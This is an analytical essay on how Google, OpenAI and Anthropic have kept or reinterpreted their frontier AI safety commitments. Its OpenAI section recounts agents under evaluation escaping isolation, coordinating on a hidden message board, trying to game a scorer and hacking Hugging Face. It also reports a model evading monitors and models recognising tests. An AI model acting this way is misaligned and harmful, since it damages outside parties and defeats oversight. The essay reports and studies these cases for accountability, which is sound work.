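Gemini 2.5 Pro became available on 25 March 2025. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, says anyone could use it for free and calls it arguably the most capable model any company had released by then. Google published nothing about safety testing that day.

According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said in early April that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the public got access to the model. On the same day it began offering "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model.

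Google's own documents support PauseAI on this point. In a footnote to a later edition of the card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the company says it has renamed the model it previously called "Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So one model went without a card under the first label and received one under the second.

Google had used the "experimental" label before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, was released only as an experimental model. But if the label excuses a company from publishing a model card, the company may never have to publish one for a model that stays experimental.

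Google promised the White House that it would report on its models' abilities and limits. At Seoul it promised to assess models before deploying them and to explain how, "if at all", outside bodies such as governments take part in the assessment. Neither text sets a deadline for publishing a model's results. PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of the promise to assess and explicitly violated the promise to explain.

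The first charge is weak because the promise concerns testing, which Google said it had done. The second is stronger because Google didn't answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute. On 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in later technical reports up to June. The words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no government took part, but they don't clearly allow it to give no answer.

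Google told Kahn and Nolan (2025) that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would accompany the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page model card "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. Other companies had similar problems that spring. Fortune noted that OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before publishing its report on it.

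In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, which had set out its case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google replied in a statement to TIME that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not named a government tester for the model until then, five months after its release.

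### When an update needs new tests

By the time of the second dispute, Google had a written rule about updates. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, uses thresholds called critical capability levels. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and a later version "if the model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

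Google checks whether that has happened by running general benchmarks, for example after a round of training. If the results warrant a full assessment, it runs "early warning" tests for particular dangers. Each test has an alert threshold, set low enough that a model should reach it before the critical level. A model below the alert threshold therefore gives Google some assurance about the next few versions as well.

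Google's reason for the rule is that a material change in ability may change the risks or undermine the argument for accepting them. Google keeps some discretion, since it need not repeat steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". It doesn't promise to publish the results. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate governments.

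### The Deep Think upgrade

Deep Think is a way of running a Gemini model with more reasoning before it answers. In August 2025, Google published a separate card for an earlier version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). That November, it held back the first Gemini 3 version for safety testing, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as "an optional setting", which suggests that a new version of Deep Think isn't a new model.

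On 12 February 2026 Google released what it called a "major upgrade". The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, gives many benchmark scores but does not mention safety tests. Some of the scores are shown below. Those for Gemini 3 Pro come from a later product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Upgraded Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 31.1% | 84.6% |
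| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions, no tools) | 37.5% | 48.4% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 2512 | 3455 |
| Chemistry Olympiad 2025 (theory) | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.0% | 81.5% |

The comparison slightly overstates the upgrade, because the Gemini 3 Pro scores are for its ordinary reasoning mode, not the previous Deep Think. Still, most of these rows are hard to read as anything but a material increase in performance. Google could reply that abstract puzzles aren't dangerous and that the stated reason for the rule concerns risk. OpenAI similarly used the explanation beside its own rule to narrow the rule.

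The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its initial statement, saying that the upgrade didn't trigger the framework's requirements but that it had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly.

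On 19 February, a week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this model since the upgrade, so users apparently had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the previous model.

Google has since confirmed most of that inference. In its release post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google called the new model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to the previous week's results. Its product page now labels the 84.6% score "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think Feb 2026". The scores are also consistent with the inference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, which accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro's score and the 84.6%.

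Gallagher's phrase "an entirely new model" is more doubtful, because Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". That might also explain the spokesperson's first answer, if Google thought of both as one model at different stages. Google hasn't disclosed whether the version in use on 12 February was identical to the one it released on the 19th, or on which days it ran the extra tests.

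The evidence therefore shows a release without a published assessment and an explanation that Google had to correct, but it doesn't show that Google skipped testing. If Google ran adequate tests before 12 February, it met the framework's requirement while denying that the requirement applied.

### The argument that a mode is not a model

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google when people still believed that only the mode had changed. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that a model's ability depends on how much computing power is used for each answer. Brown argues that anyone willing to spend enough on Gemini 3 Pro could already have got better results than Deep Think gives, so the release itself changed little. He thinks companies should instead measure what a model can do when a user spends, say, $1,000 on a task.

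Mowshowitz replied that the tests were necessary either way. If users could already get these results from Gemini 3 Pro, Google should have tested for them when it released that model. If Google's method was better than anything users could build, the method needed its own tests. Making an expensive technique easy to use also helps a malicious user who couldn't have worked it out alone.

Brown's proposal is good. A test at a high level of spending would cover later modes of the same model, so the label would matter less. But it wouldn't have covered this release, because most of the measured gain came from a better underlying model.

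### What the late results showed

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation focused on Deep Think. The model reached none of the critical levels. It gave accurate and usable information about biological, chemical and similar weapons, but not enough detail at critical stages to help attackers significantly.

The model's average score on a set of AI research tasks, measured against human experts, rose from 1.04 to 1.27. The model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out facts about its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. One of these tests concerned how often overseers check on the model. Its results on other situational awareness tests were uneven, and Google placed it below the alert threshold.

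Relying on the old tests would have been least safe in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold there, so it no longer had the safety margin that normally lets Google apply one version's assessment to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even better at cyber tasks, though still below the critical level. Deep Think did not improve its performance on them, even with a lot of computing power.

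There is no public evidence that the seven-day delay harmed anyone. If the card is right, a prompt report would probably not have changed the decision to release, but outsiders could not have known that on 12 February.

### Late reports and missing tests

A missing test and a late report carry very different risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larkfield's update, L4.5, is dangerous enough to add $1 million of harm a week. Tests would catch 80% of such cases, and Larkfield would then hold the model back. All these numbers are invented. For each week that Larkfield leaves L4.5 on sale without testing it, the expected cost is

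$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$80{,}000$$

If Larkfield runs the tests on time but publishes them late, the only cost comes from dangers that the tests missed and an outside reader would have spotted. If a reader would spot one in ten of these, each week of delay costs

$$0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$2{,}000$$

A missing test is forty times worse than a late report. But until the report appears, customers and regulators can't tell whether the company skipped the test or just hasn't published the results. They have to rely on the company's account, which changed within days in February.

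Failing to publish a model's risks also affects other companies. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, complained that companies which publish their risks get scrutiny while those that publish nothing avoid it. Critics had used OpenAI's own system card to build their case against it, but had no such card to examine for Google.

### The case for experimental releases

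Releasing a model in stages can be safer than launching it all at once. Real users find faults that laboratory tests miss, and a company can more easily withdraw a model from a few hundred testers than from everyone. If every trial needed full documentation, companies might run fewer trials and learn about faults later. Google recognises in its framework that small, private deployments may pose much less risk than large, public ones.

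This argument depends on who gets access, whatever the company calls the release. Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental was open to anyone. Google offered the upgraded Deep Think only to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers, engineers and businesses. A subscription fee limits the number of users, but Google can't tell from it what a customer intends to do. Since Google said it had already tested both models, publishing a page of results on the first day would have taken little extra work.

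Google later restricted a release much more tightly, as a safeguard. On 30 September 2026, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave only limited access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, two months after the Deep Think dispute, Google DeepMind closed part of the gap with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The new version treats any release to people outside Google as an external deployment and lets Google skip the full assessment only for low-risk deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers. A model that anyone can use for free wouldn't qualify for this exception, whatever its label.

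The new version also adds "material capability change assessments", which Google runs on versions of a model after a round of training to decide whether a full assessment is needed. Frontier Risk welcomes the clearer process in its largely favourable review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Google has narrowed the rule for reassessing updates, though. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough to require a further assessment. Under version 3.1, Google must also "believe" that the increase could materially undermine its argument for accepting the risks. In September 2025, Google gave that possibility as the reason for the rule. It is now a second condition, and Google decides whether it is met. In its list of changes, Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

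A reasonable argument for the new condition is that almost every update raises some benchmark, and a company that runs every danger test each time has less time to test the models that need it most. Google says it "may" also run lighter versions of the danger tests to inform its decision, but it does not commit to doing so.

Google now counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably counts as a version of Gemini 3 Pro under this definition, so a repeat of the February release would fall under the narrower trigger. Google's position at the time was that a large gain in ability didn't require a new assessment, and the current text would support that position better than the earlier text did.

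Google's promise on disclosure is still limited to informing governments in serious cases, but it went further for Gemini 4 Argon. It published an explanatory post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), dated 13 October, thirteen days after the limited release. It also published a long report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone, and sections on independent external testing. Version 3.1 would still allow Google to publish less, or later, for its next model.

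## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The disputed readings by OpenAI, xAI and Google of their safety commitments caused no known harm. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left some of its safeguards off for the test. Critics soon argued that the models were dangerous enough to trigger OpenAI's promise to halt development.

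### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI removed the filters that customers encounter and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just gone on sale. OpenAI ran each model as thousands of separate agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

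The agents got around both restrictions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for the research group METR, and Greenblatt works for another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI's own report didn't count the attacking agents, but the company called METR's figure accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

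OpenAI had unknowingly given many of the agents impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

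Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They also took credentials for other internal systems and copied some private data to public pages. They used accounts on four other services and took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

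The break-in harmed outsiders, but the harm was far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible while the attack was under way. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

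The attack happened during internal use, so holding back a public release would not have prevented it. Nobody outside OpenAI had access to the research model, and the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol has stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*.

### The wording of the threshold

"Critical" is the higher of the two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the only one at which OpenAI promised to stop work on a model. In cybersecurity, a model can reach it in either of two ways:

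- Without human intervention, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do so for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when its user has supplied only "a high level desired goal".

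OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts thought the July models had crossed this line. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading would put the models at Critical because they had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. The table compares the incident with each phrase of the threshold. The first four rows cover the first way of reaching Critical, and the other three cover the second.

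| Phrase | Evidence that the models met it | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | The agents found and used several unknown flaws | Very little |
| "of all severity levels" | They gained administrator control of several systems | They may not have shown that they could exploit the most serious kinds of flaw |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They got into Hugging Face's production systems and OpenAI's research systems | Two main victims may not be "many", and a site for sharing models may not be "critical" |
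| "without human intervention" | Nobody directed the attack | Very little |
| "novel strategies" | They devised a long attack that used unknown flaws | They also relied on credentials that people had left exposed online |
| "hardened targets" | OpenAI later wrote of "hardened production environments" | The exposed credentials made entry easier |
| "a high level desired goal" | Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, or how | OpenAI had told them to carry out advanced attacks, though on other software |

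Johnston himself raised the doubt about "of all severity levels". He said OpenAI might require a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. The incident offers some support for that defence, because when the agents exploited an operating system during their attack on OpenAI, they used a flaw that was already public. But the phrase is badly drafted however one reads it. Taken literally, it would exclude a model that could find only the most dangerous flaws.

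The doubt about severity also affects only the first route, and meeting either one is enough. The critics have a better case on the second. OpenAI's framework lists operations that use novel zero-days as an example of novel cyber operations, so the use of exposed credentials doesn't make the whole attack ordinary. OpenAI would also have trouble arguing that the targets weren't hardened, because it wrote in its technical report that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", although it was drawing a lesson about security there, not rating a model.

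OpenAI could also argue that it defined Critical as something "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents carried out this break-in. Wijk and colleagues did find that the agents achieved things together that they could not have done alone. But OpenAI's stated method is to test a model at its highest settings and with the best available "scaffolds", the software around a model that helps it to act, because a determined attacker would use them too. The same reasoning applies to running many agents, since a criminal with enough money could also run 700 copies.

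The research model therefore probably met the second definition, but whether it met the first is open to dispute. OpenAI didn't tie either definition to a test score and decides by "holistic judgment", so outsiders can argue that a model meets a definition but can't cite a result that settles the question.

OpenAI's promise to halt lasts only until it has "specified" a standard, which a company could do quickly. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during a Critical model's development, so it couldn't fairly resume work just by writing the standard.

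### What OpenAI said about the research model

When Nolan asked whether the models met the Critical standard, OpenAI didn't answer directly. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it would take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee for review under the framework.

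OpenAI's later statements imply that it had not rated the research model Critical, but it doesn't appear to have published an assessment explaining why. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI called a different model, Astra, the first it was designating as Critical.

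This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's caution about other models. In February, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out, and in August it treated Astra as Critical for the same reason. It is hard to see how anyone could have ruled out Critical for the research model after July.

The lack of a Critical rating made little practical difference for that one model. By 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it. The promise required this, though OpenAI did not say that the promise applied. But a Critical rating would also have obliged OpenAI to specify what safeguards such a model needs before resuming work on it, and would have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets the threshold.

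### Whether the disputed safeguards would have prevented it

In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it had to apply misalignment safeguards internally only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Johnston argued in July that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had it, and asked where the safeguards were. Agents that pursue an attack for days without direction seem to fit OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's narrower reading of its commitment didn't exempt them, and that reading can't fully explain what went wrong.

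Most of the evidence that such safeguards would have helped comes from OpenAI. Before the incident, it had monitors that read models' written reasoning to look for misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring in place by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. On 1 September, it said it believed the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident.

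OpenAI first said it had left these protections off on purpose because it was testing hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove refusals, which would hide how well a model can hack, but a poor reason to go without monitoring, since a monitor can watch for agents leaving the test without interfering with what they do inside it. OpenAI now requires monitoring in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so it evidently considers monitoring compatible with capability testing.

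There are several reasons to doubt that the safeguards would have been enough. OpenAI ran its checks afterwards, with monitors that it had improved by studying this very incident, and the figure of "more than a day" describes the August system. No outsider has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and left out its own investigation and planned fixes. (OpenAI does have some reason to be believed here, since it is admitting that it had a working safeguard and didn't use it.)

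Earlier warnings hadn't led anyone to stop the tests for good. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents doing much the same in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of those new runs, and staff might have responded to another alert in the same way.

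The stricter reading might not have covered these tests. The rule concerned "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have applied it in full to the coding agents its staff used every day without treating an evaluation as that kind of deployment. Only a small number of staff used the research model. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, which is large-scale by most standards.

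For the February reading to have made the difference, the stricter one would have had to extend monitoring to evaluations, the monitors would have had to catch the agents in time, and someone would have had to stop the run. Suppose the chances of these are 30%, 90% and 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the combined chance falls:

$$0.30 \times 0.90 \times 0.60 \approx 0.16$$

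OpenAI's checks are mainly relevant to the 90% figure. Even if its monitors were nearly perfect, the stricter reading could still have had a low chance of preventing the attack. There is good evidence that missing monitoring contributed to the break-in, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's February interpretation did.

The Critical threshold might have offered another chance to prevent the attack. OpenAI couldn't have known a test's results before running it, but in late June agents had already used an unknown flaw to take administrator control of an internal service. Taking over one service doesn't meet the threshold, which refers to "many" systems, but OpenAI had also promised extra safeguards during development for models it forecast would reach Critical. If staff had treated the June episode as evidence about the model's abilities, and not only as a security fault to repair, they might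 have added those safeguards before the tests resumed.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The warnings in May and June are the most obvious evidence for that allegation. OpenAI had given its side in a technical report in August, before the suit. It blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals all played a part. It also stressed that the agents had used previously unknown flaws to leave an environment it had tested. It said the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Even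 if that is true, it may not help OpenAI much, because other people in the company had seen the board weeks earlier.

OpenAI wrote in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report published the same day it wrote "could have". The difference matters for a claim about foreseeability, because "should have" comes close to admitting a failure, while "could have" only describes a missed opportunity.

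OpenAI has also defended its compliance with SB 53, in response to a separate complaint from the Midas Project about missing risk ratings. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the company was "confident" it complied.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model to which OpenAI openly applied the Critical rule. On 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

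OpenAI gave more than one reason for the pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and pointed to Astra's rating. Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused certain training to strengthen its systems. Both reasons could be true, but they leave it unclear whether OpenAI was keeping its promise about Critical models or responding to an emergency.

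The pause was also narrower than "halt further development" suggests. After two weeks, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI can fairly say that its promise lasts only until it has specified a suitable standard, but the standard it described was general. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain a model's own misaligned actions. OpenAI gave no failure rate or response time for either requirement.

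OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, using flaws it had discovered itself. It had also found two previously unknown flaws while working on a benchmark. These results cover only a few systems, and OpenAI didn't say it had checked every level of severity, so it doesn't seem to require literal proof of "all severity levels" in "many" systems. That weakens the best argument for keeping the July research model below Critical, although a browser and an operating system may be harder targets than the ones the agents attacked.

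OpenAI has emphasised that Astra wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But it disclosed in the technical report that another unreleased model from the same family took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model's later training differed from Astra's, and later training shapes much of a model's behaviour.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the model. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs when it had no production safeguards, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise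 tests.

The card also reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitoring that OpenAI believes would have caught the July agents may therefore be less reliable with Astra, even if Astra is less inclined to misbehave.

OpenAI wrote that its framework requires safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". This is consistent with the condition OpenAI added in February. The company has kept its narrower reading of the rule, but Astra meets the condition.

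### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that internal testing had shown it fell short of the company's safety standards. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to present a new model.

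This is good evidence that a company can use its discretion to tighten a rule. Under the framework, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The word "quite" suggests a near miss, which a company looking for an excuse could have called a pass. The model might also have passed under a fixed test score from 2025, much as L5 would have passed under Larkfield's ten break-ins.

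But neither report specifies the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or how far short it fell, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI holds later models to the same standard. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't restrict its use inside the company, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

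## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a promise to pause to public goals

OpenAI's promise to halt was still in force when critics said its models had reached the Critical level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a similar promise in February 2026, before the company had reached the level that would have tested that promise. It now relies mainly on goals that it sets and grades itself. One argument for the change was that requiring a company to stop when it finds a danger gives it a strong reason to avoid finding any.

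### The promise and its exception

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy divided safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to specify them later.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, Anthropic singled out its "commitment to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their deployment, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the matching safety level. It added that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

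*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares successive wordings of the policy's exception for competitors, which widened over time. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a condition that an ordinary competitor could meet. If it loosened its restrictions on those grounds, Anthropic said, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

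In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the new approach "more flexible" and said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The commitment remained, but it now had a much wider exception, which Anthropic put in a footnote.

The company was more open about its breaches. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it fell short of the letter of version 1 several times. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in others it omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay can hardly have mattered, but the omissions were more serious because they could have made a model look weaker than it was, though Anthropic judged the risk low.

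Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under this version, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

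### The security standard in May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and its only change made ASL-3 easier to meet. All of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2 at the time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month.

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be capable of the theft.

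That is a fair argument about how likely insider theft is, but it applies less to the harm a theft could do. One employee who copied the weights could pass them to any number of people, who could then run the model without filters.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff were confused about what this standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met that lower bar even without some of the controls it had built. The May revision adopted the lower bar days before the standard applied. Larkfield did much the same a week before launch, when it raised its limit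 to fifteen break-ins, although Anthropic published its reason. There is no public evidence that an insider has stolen the weights of a Claude model.

### What ASL-3 achieved

The other half of ASL-3 deals with misuse, and it is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did. To meet its requirements, Anthropic developed classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to trick without something very like the policy.

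Besides the research, engineers had to build the classifiers into every product and keep their running costs low. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities, and a published standard backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

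How much protection this provided is less clear. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post estimated that anyone could get past the filters of almost any model in about ten hours. One of the researchers who had beaten Anthropic's biology filters replied that it had taken closer to 40 hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the flaw when they reported it. Forty hours isn't much to someone who plans to spend months making a weapon, but the many failed attempts during that time give the company a chance to notice the attack.

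ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. A gap of that length must have opened by September 2025, when version 2.2 and its promise to pause were still in force, but strict wording doesn't help if nobody notices the failure.

### Tests that can't settle the question

Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer argue convincingly that its model was unable to help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not found that the model could do so.

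In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But these results don't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is very different from growing one. A better test would compare how novices perform in a real laboratory with and without the model's help. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

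In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was one of the thresholds in version 2.2. It admitted that this threshold, too, was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required only security that Anthropic already had and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

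This ambiguity undermined one of the original hopes for the policy. Anthropic had expected crossing a threshold to be a clear event that it could present to governments and other companies as proof that they needed to act. A company that says only that it can't rule out a danger has a much weaker case.

### How a costly trigger affects the finding

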